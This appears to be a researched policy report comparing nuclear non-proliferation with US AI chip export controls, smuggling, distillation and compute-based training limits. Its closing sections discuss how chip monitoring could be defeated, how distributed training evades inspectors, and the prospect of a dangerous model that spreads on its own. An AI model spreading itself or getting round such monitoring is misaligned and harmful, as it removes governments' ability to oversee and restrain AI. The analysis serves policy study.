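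The offer restrained these governments because the supplier could withdraw it and seemed willing to. In other cases one of these conditions was missing. France chose reactors that did not depend on foreign fuel, and the United States never threatened it with sanctions. India and Pakistan faced sanctions in the late 1970s, but the United States waived them when it had other priorities. South Africa's leaders thought sanctions would continue even if they gave up the bomb, because many governments also opposed apartheid.

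This leverage can also pass to other suppliers. In a policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, Miller warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry leaves the United States less able to use trade in this way.

### Other reasons countries went without

Many of the treaty's members gave up little, because they could not have built a bomb or had no enemy to deter with one. Miller's figure for industrial capacity is consistent with this. Counting all these members as successes would exaggerate the treaty's effect. A more demanding test is the 28 countries he lists that had power reactors operating or under construction at some point and never seriously pursued a weapon. They include Japan, West Germany and Finland, which had nuclear-armed rivals nearby.

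American security guarantees are a large part of why Japan and West Germany did not build nuclear weapons. In Taiwan and South Korea, the threat of losing American protection mattered at least as much as the threat of losing nuclear fuel. But a guarantee works only while the ally trusts it. South Korea began its weapons programme after the United States had started to withdraw troops, even though American nuclear weapons were still on its soil. Sweden had no formal guarantee.

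Miller concludes that American sanctions alone have rarely forced a country to stop a programme already under way, though they can allow time for a change of leader or a better offer. Their effect on governments that never started a programme is harder to see, because sanctions are not imposed when the threat of them works.

The effect of norms, the shared belief that acquiring the bomb is wrong, is the hardest to isolate. Japan has public opposition to nuclear weapons, an American security guarantee and a power industry that would suffer if its uranium were cut off, and Miller does not claim to separate their effects. Norms may matter most by making other pressures easier to apply. A government that has promised not to build a bomb, and whose neighbours have promised the same, has to hide any weapons programme and explain itself if the programme is found.

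### Iran since June 2025

Iran has belonged to the treaty since 1970 and argues that Article IV entitles it to make nuclear fuel. In 2015 it accepted strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). Iran denies that it wants a weapon.

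The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published a Persian text of the IAEA's latest report, which describes what happened next. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed on terms for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the deal on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding that Iran account for the uranium.

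A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more American and Israeli strikes on nuclear sites. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council. By November the inspectors had been unable to track the uranium for about 18 months, and the agency said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly adds that this failure of verification is not evidence that Iran has diverted any material. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, saw no sign in October that Iran had tried to repair the damaged sites.

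Bushehr, Iran's only working nuclear power station, was the one place the inspectors could still visit in 2026. This fits Miller's argument that power stations are the visible part of a nuclear programme. The danger in Iran comes from the enrichment plants, which Article IV arguably permits but a country with one power station hardly needs.

Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany insisted at the agency's November meeting that Iran could not suspend inspections on its own. It also reports that Iran, Russia and China had jointly declared the day before that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended.

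The strikes on Iran may change how other governments judge the treaty's bargain. Iran stayed in the treaty, and two nuclear-armed states bombed facilities that were under inspection, whereas North Korea left and built weapons that deter such an attack. But Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors and enriched uranium far beyond what its power station used, so a country that had done neither would have less reason to fear an attack.

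### The 2026 review conference

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the latest conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected this and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

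Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional dispute had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022. On that view, the failures reflect the need for consensus more than a lack of support for the treaty. Members still endorsed its general aims, but the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

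The treaty stays in force even without an agreed document, because its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. That decision also left countries without nuclear weapons with less leverage over Article VI, since they can no longer refuse to renew the treaty if the nuclear powers do not disarm. Before the talks collapsed, the negotiators had dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START.

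## United States export controls on AI chips since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the United States began to require licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports, wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make "certain high-end chips used in military applications", according to the law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). The controls bind sellers, as the nuclear exporters' rules do. China never agreed to them, and Chinese companies have strong reasons to look for computing power elsewhere.

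Chips are easier to control than anything else an AI developer needs. Researchers change jobs, methods appear in published papers, and a finished model is a file. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the largest open models are about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which rely on a few suppliers of memory and of the machines that print the circuits. Developers also need many chips, and Barnett says training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000. The 2022 rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, so that China could not easily make replacements.

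### The A800, the H800 and the H20

The 2022 rule covered chips that reached both of two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second was the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, which Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer Related Export Controls* gives as 600 gigabytes a second. This speed matters because thousands of chips train a model together and constantly exchange results.

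Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, sold a chip called the A100. It performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it also slowed the links of the much faster H100 and sold the result as the H800.

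| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | Performance density | On sale to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | until 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | 2022–2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 19 | no |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 2024 to April 2025 |

In October 2023 BIS stopped counting link speed, explaining that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI", as Export Compliance Daily reported. The new rule covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more. It also uses performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to prevent sellers from staying under the cap with smaller chips that are just as powerful for their size. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more is covered if it scores at least 1,600.

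BIS also added a tier below these limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that sellers had to notify the government before exporting certain chips in this tier. A chip falls into it with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Its score is about 1 percent too low for the first test, and its density is about 10 percent too low for the second.

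These are cases of redesign, like the cruisers navies built to exactly 10,000 tons, but they defeated the rule to different degrees. The A800 and H800 kept all of the original chips' processing power, so for a year the rule did little more than slow the links. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's processing power, so it is poor for training. But the rule no longer limited link speed and had never limited memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 fast links and more memory than the H100. Memory helps a chip run a finished model quickly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, complained that the H20 was well ahead of anything Chinese companies could make, particularly in memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He proposed setting the limit just above what China can produce, instead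 of at a fixed number.

China imported almost $18 billion of H20 chips before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. Together, these chips had about as much processing power as 220,000 H100s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

### Washington's own reversals

Since 2025 the controls have also changed because American officials partly withdrew them.

| Date | Decision | Effect on Chinese buyers |
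|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Commerce requires a licence for the H20 | tighter |
| May 2025 | Commerce drops the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, days before it would have applied | a planned limit disappears |
| July 2025 | Commerce lets H20 sales resume | looser |
| November 2025 | The White House refuses to allow the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newest chips | unchanged |
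| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the H200 for a 25 percent fee | looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts rented computing and adds five countries to its licensing list | tighter |

The H200 decision was the largest concession, since the chip is almost six times as powerful as the H20. According to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025), officials saw it as a compromise because they did not want to sell China Nvidia's best chips, but thought that selling it none would help Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, win customers. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such licences and began reviewing applications case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, including enough supply for American buyers and testing by an independent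 American laboratory.

By May 2026 the government had approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship to China, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Most were Nvidia H200s or a similar chip from AMD. An H200 has the same processing score as an H100, so the approved chips had more total computing power than all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's central estimate. But a Commerce official said in July that very few had shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping them.

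Beijing did not want its companies to buy the H200, which the United States had offered as an alternative to the banned chips, and China largely turned it down. Chinese officials told some firms that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Taiwan had accepted American nuclear fuel in the 1970s even though this gave Washington leverage over its electricity supply. China, however, had just seen the United States stop H20 sales and restart them three months later, and it wanted to protect its domestic chip industry.

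As of December 2026, BIS still blocks exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China and reviews licence applications for H200s case by case. Companies with headquarters in China need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026, after reports that Chinese firms' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had been buying top chips without a licence. Quartz (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the requirement dates from 2023.

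The November rule goes further. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to about 45 countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt in those five. Data centres anywhere in the world also need a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power from these chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, far fewer than it takes to train a leading model. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

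### Smuggling and rented computing

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It is 90 percent confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI first added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It adjusted this total for weak allegations and for undetected cases, assuming that investigators detect between 10 and 80 percent, and got a central figure of about 530,000. It then estimated the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal, by multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, and got about 700,000. The final estimate combines the two.

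Two earlier estimates fall in the same range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its model of the Chinese market from CNAS.

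In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Two cases make up most of the documented total. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. According to the indictment, at least $510 million worth of servers reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later counted at Megaspeed's sites. The United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.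 Neither case has produced a verdict.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed it was happening, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investment site.

The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China between April and July 2025, while the H20 was banned. Grey-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the ban, which suggests that some buyers had only wanted a substitute for the H20. But the chip in greatest demand was the far more powerful B200, so lawful H20s could not have satisfied the whole market.

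Chinese companies could legally relocate their computing by renting chips abroad. A company could train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited the number of chips many countries could buy, so dropping it allowed more of this renting.

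The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented computing supplied about 24 percent of China's AI computing power in 2026 and smuggled chips about 22 percent, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint. Smuggled chips would make up 29 percent (22 ÷ 76) if rented computing were excluded, close to the one-third that Epoch AI found for the end of 2025.

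BIS took four years to restrict renting, and enforcement is limited. Only eight American export-control officers worked abroad in 2025, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia. Congress has funded more officers. Some people in the industry expect the November rule to increase smuggling, because small data-centre companies with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to send their chips to China.

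### Chinese chips

Chinese manufacturers appear to be replacing Nvidia quickly. The research firm TrendForce expects them to supply nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chips in 2026, up from 45 percent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026).

A company can hold a large share of a restricted market and still produce little computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that without foreign memory chips this figure could drop to about 1 percent by 2028. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. One reason, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview with the former American official Chris McGuire, is that Huawei probably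 cannot get beyond an older manufacturing process, so it cannot pack in more transistors as its competitors do.

Of 22 notable models that Chinese companies had built by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). Domestic chips have therefore made up for far less of the shortage of Nvidia chips than smuggling or renting has, at least for training. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment help explain this, because they limit how many good chips China can make, regardless of demand.

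### Distillation

A developer can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Many uses are legitimate. CNAS (2026) notes that companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, and that OpenAI sells tools for this. The dispute is about the unauthorised, large-scale use of American models to build Chinese ones. Chip controls do not cover a model's answers, so distillation substitutes for some of the chips.

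In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three competing Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. China has rejected American accusations of this kind.

The Institute for Progress estimates that American developers have about 16 times as much computing power for training as Chinese developers, which by itself would imply a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). This inference is weak because Chinese researchers' own skill and the methods that American companies have published would also narrow the gap, and the calculation counts their effects as distillation.

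### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek inventive

In December 2024 DeepSeek released a model called V3, and in January 2025 a version trained to reason through problems step by step. They performed nearly as well as the best American models, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Many commentators concluded that the controls had forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

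DeepSeek's technical report says the company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.6 million. The report says this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes the price of buying the chips, so it is not the cost of building DeepSeek's models from scratch.

The engineers clearly worked around the H800's slow links. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate and exchange data at the same time. V3 is made of many small networks, called experts, and each piece of text uses only a few. The engineers limited how many groups of chips any one piece could be sent to. In a 2025 paper, they named the reduced link speed as one of the constraints they had designed for. This is good evidence that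 the 2022 rule caused some specific inventions.

V3 is weaker evidence that the controls made Chinese AI more efficient overall. It also saved computing power by using 8-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic and by activating only a fraction of the model at a time. Both techniques save money with or without export controls, and American developers were working on them too. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's interest in efficient models came partly from limited access to chips, but also from limited capital and the government's priorities. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says only that scarcity "likely incentivized" many of the innovations. Nobody has compared Chinese engineers with a similar group who had all the chips they wanted, as Dugoua compared substitutes for CFCs with unrelated chemicals.

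Nvidia could lawfully sell H800s to China until the 2023 rule. Those who think the controls simply came too late therefore argue that V3 is evidence of what a company could do with nearly unrestricted chips, and little evidence about the later, stricter limits. The H800's processing power was indeed nearly unrestricted, but its slower links were a real handicap, and DeepSeek's engineers spent effort on them that users of H100s could spend elsewhere.

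DeepSeek's own staff have described the scarcity of chips as a handicap. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. When DeepSeek published V3.2 in late 2025, its researchers wrote that the model had less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because they had used less computing power to train it. More efficient methods also help whoever has the most chips, especially since DeepSeek publishes its own.

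### How far behind Chinese models are

Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models in late 2026 score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Most Chinese developers let anyone download their best models, so this gap also roughly measures how far open models trail the leading closed ones.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on the test. In March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead on Arena, a site where users vote for the answer they prefer. But the American and British governments jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, and found it significantly weaker than the newest American models at cyber tasks. BIS justified the controls on military grounds, so the cyber result is more relevant to them than users' preferences.

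The difference in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 percent of the AI computing power produced since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China made itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share at about an eighth of the world's total, counting rented computing power.

People who think the controls have failed point to the six-month gap and to the many routes around the rules. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* compares them with the Western export controls of the Cold War, which delayed the Soviet bloc but did not stop it from acquiring technology. Huang argues instead that the bans help China build its own industry. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China "will win" the AI race, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*. He also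 had a commercial reason to oppose the bans, because he expected China's market to be worth $50 billion.

Defenders reply that delay was the most the controls could achieve. Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports Moolenaar's argument that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. He argued that its next chip would be worse because Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

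The two sides are partly measuring different things, because a large advantage in computing power produces a fairly small lead in time. If a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, and each doubling adds the same amount, then each adds a little over three months. Controls that halved China's computing power would therefore have lengthened the American lead by about three months, or about a month and a half if distillation recovers half of that gain. On these assumptions, the controls could have worked as intended and still left Chinese models only months behind.

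The evidence suggests that the controls have been partly effective, rather than a complete failure or a lasting barrier. They have deprived China of a great deal of computing power, and Chinese developers say they feel the shortage. But the controls have not prevented those developers from later reaching the levels of capability that American developers reached first. Better training methods also weaken the controls, because the same number of chips can produce a more capable model each year.

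The effects of the November rule should show how much of China's progress depended on rented chips. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* reports that renting would have supplied about half of the growth in China's computing power in 2027, and that the rule might halve that contribution. It also says that several Chinese laboratories now plan to release new models once a year or less, instead of every six months. If they do, and the gap widens, that will be stronger evidence for the controls than anything from the controls' first four years.

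## Limits on the computing power used to train AI

Export controls limit who can buy AI chips. Some laws and proposals instead regulate what developers do with the chips they have. These rules are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication.

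A developer can calculate the total computation used in training from its own records. DeepSeek used 2.788 million H800 chip-hours to train V3, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if each chip ran at a third of its full speed of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

Legislators care about what a model can do, but nobody knows that until the model exists. Training compute predicts capability fairly well, and a developer has to plan and pay for it beforehand. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford training on that scale.

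### What current laws require

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of July 2026. The developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that such a model might pose a systemic risk because many people use it, or because of scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

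California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that computing power used for later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Developers must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and update it every year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same computing threshold and imposes similar duties. Before it became law, the bill also had a threshold in dollars, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

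None of these laws bans training a large model. Developers who cross a threshold must do testing and paperwork, which cost little compared with the training itself, so the laws give them much less reason to circumvent the limits than a ban would.

### A proposal to prohibit large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fear that companies will build AI far smarter than people at every mental task before anyone knows how to control it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose a ban that a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce until researchers had learned to control such AI, which might take decades.

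| | Training compute | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed agreement, lower threshold | 10^22 FLOP | training needs approval and monitoring |
| Proposed agreement, upper threshold | 10^24 FLOP | training is prohibited |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | testing, risk reduction and reporting |
| California and New York | 10^26 FLOP | published safety plans and incident reports |

The ban would start at a hundredth of the American states' threshold, low enough to have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that alarmed Nvidia's investors in January 2025. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the thresholds in all three laws. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

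To enforce the ban, coalition governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and inspect how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A cluster of that size could do only modest training in a reasonable time. At 40 percent of their full 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24.

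People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Countries that stayed out of the coalition would face export controls and possibly sanctions. If a country set out to build superintelligence anyway, the coalition might try to disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and exposing sensitive information to foreign inspectors. They also accept that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign it. They suggest starting with transparency and building up to a ban in stages.

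### How fast the required compute falls

A fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive over time because developers find ways to reach the same capability with less compute. This is called algorithmic progress, although it also includes better training data. Researchers express it as a yearly factor. At 3× a year, a capability that takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train now would take 10^24 FLOP a year from now. Published estimates range from about 3× to 60× a year, partly because they measure different things.

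The estimate of 3× comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The paper estimates that between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. It leaves out post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions or to reason, so its figure probably understates progress since 2023.

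The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues measured performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. Individual tests stop being informative within a few years, because new models answer almost everything correctly. The researchers therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

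capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, made by Meta, because the models within a family differ in compute but use the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of better methods was worth as much as multiplying training compute by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

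That figure depends heavily on k, which the researchers estimated from only twelve models. If extra compute contributes less to capability, better methods must account for more of the improvement. The Llama 2 family alone implies progress of 4× a year, and the Llama 3.1 family alone implies 20×. Across the three families, the uncertainty ranges from 1× (no progress) to 50×.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the proposed ban, produced the highest estimate. His *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls after a developer first reaches it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, he identified the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median line showed the compute needed falling by 16× a year. An average that gave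 more weight to the scores he trusted most showed it falling by 57×, which he rounds to 60×.

The individual lines ranged from about 2× to 30,000× a year, which suggests that the method is fragile. The steepest started with xAI's Grok 3, which had used a great deal of compute for its score. About a week later, Anthropic released a model that scored in the same range with far less compute. Scher agrees that nobody improved the methods that much in a week. When a critic objected that his results depended on Grok 3 and one other compute-heavy model, he removed both and got an average of 44× and about the same median. His best guess, after considering other studies, is 20×, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure lies between 2× and 200×.

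Catching up is easier than going first, partly because of distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of a larger model's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. The author thinks better data, including model-written text, may explain more of the progress than better algorithms do. He guesses that overall progress is about 10× a year, with a likely range of 2× to 50×.

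Some of the progress may also depend on training ever larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If this advantage keeps growing with scale, most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023 could come from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. The evidence is limited because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the researchers extrapolated to 10^23.

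These findings affect which rate of progress to assume. While leading companies keep training larger models, others can copy from them, and the higher estimates may describe how fast a given capability spreads. An effective worldwide ban would stop developers from training larger models that others could copy from, and from reaching the scales at which some methods work best. Progress below the limit would then probably be slower than it is now, but it would not stop, because, as Epoch AI points out, models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

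### What happens to a limit of 10^26 FLOP

Suppose governments prohibit training above 10^26 FLOP because they fear a capability that now takes 10^27 FLOP, ten times the limit. If algorithmic progress divides the computing power required by r each year, the capability will come within the limit after 12 × ln(10) ÷ ln(r) months.

| Rate of progress | Compute needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Fits under 10^26 after |
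|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× a year | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60× a year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^21 | 7 months |

After that, a developer can build the feared model without breaking the rule. Tightening the limit delays this by less than the size of the cut suggests. Cutting it to 10^25 would add 25 months at 3× a year but only 7 months at 60×. The last row of the table becomes less believable with each year, since Scher's forecast of 20× covered only the following year.

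Developers also use more compute every year, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount used to train notable models has grown by 4.1× a year. More models therefore cross the fixed thresholds in existing laws each year, while models as capable as last year's leaders can fall below them. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem in its findings, quoted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which acknowledge that models behind the frontier may later pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation.

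### Computing that a training limit misses

A developer can also improve a model's answers by spending more computation each time someone uses it, as reasoning models do. The thresholds count only the operations used in training, so this added computation can replace some of the training computation they restrict. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training computation.

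How far this weakens a limit depends on how much computation dangerous work requires. If it requires an enormous amount, only large data centres can do it, and inspectors could already be there. Scher doubts that cost will be much of an obstacle, citing a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each.

Developers can also use distributed training, in which chips at many sites train one model together. This doesn't reduce the total training compute, so a law based on that total still applies. But it can be hard to detect, because each site may be too small to attract inspectors. Barnett, whose August 2026 paper builds on the proposed ban, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the number of chips they may contain, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Each of these measures would put more people and equipment under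 surveillance.

Developers or governments might also try to defeat the monitoring itself, and even the suspicion that a rival had succeeded could undermine an agreement.

### Whether governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Barnett argues that governments may want to restrain AI in the future but find that they no longer can. He sorts fifteen developments that could cause this into four groups and judges how easily governments could reverse each development.

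| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | owners defeat chip monitoring | existing chips spread too widely to track; many more factories make new ones | |
| Erosion of the training limit | | distributed training; failure of limits on research | algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and heavier computation in use |
| Dangerous models | | | someone trains one; someone releases one; one spreads on its own |
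| Politics | company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement | public dependence on AI; a wider spread of powerful countries or a war | |

He says the most important step is to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. Once trained, a model can run on only a few chips, so governments would have to watch far smaller clusters. A promise to delete the model would not help much, because training leaves copies on many chips and no government could prove to another that it had erased them all.

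The developments also make one another worse. For example, algorithmic progress matters more when there are many untracked chips, because people can then train dangerous models on them sooner.

Barnett's ratings are judgements, and he does not derive them from past cases. They are most convincing for knowledge, since a method that thousands of engineers have read about cannot be made secret again. He is more optimistic in rating refused inspections as reversible. He cites the Soviet Union, which rejected inspectors in 1969 and accepted them two decades later, but by then MIRVs had spread through the American and Soviet arsenals.

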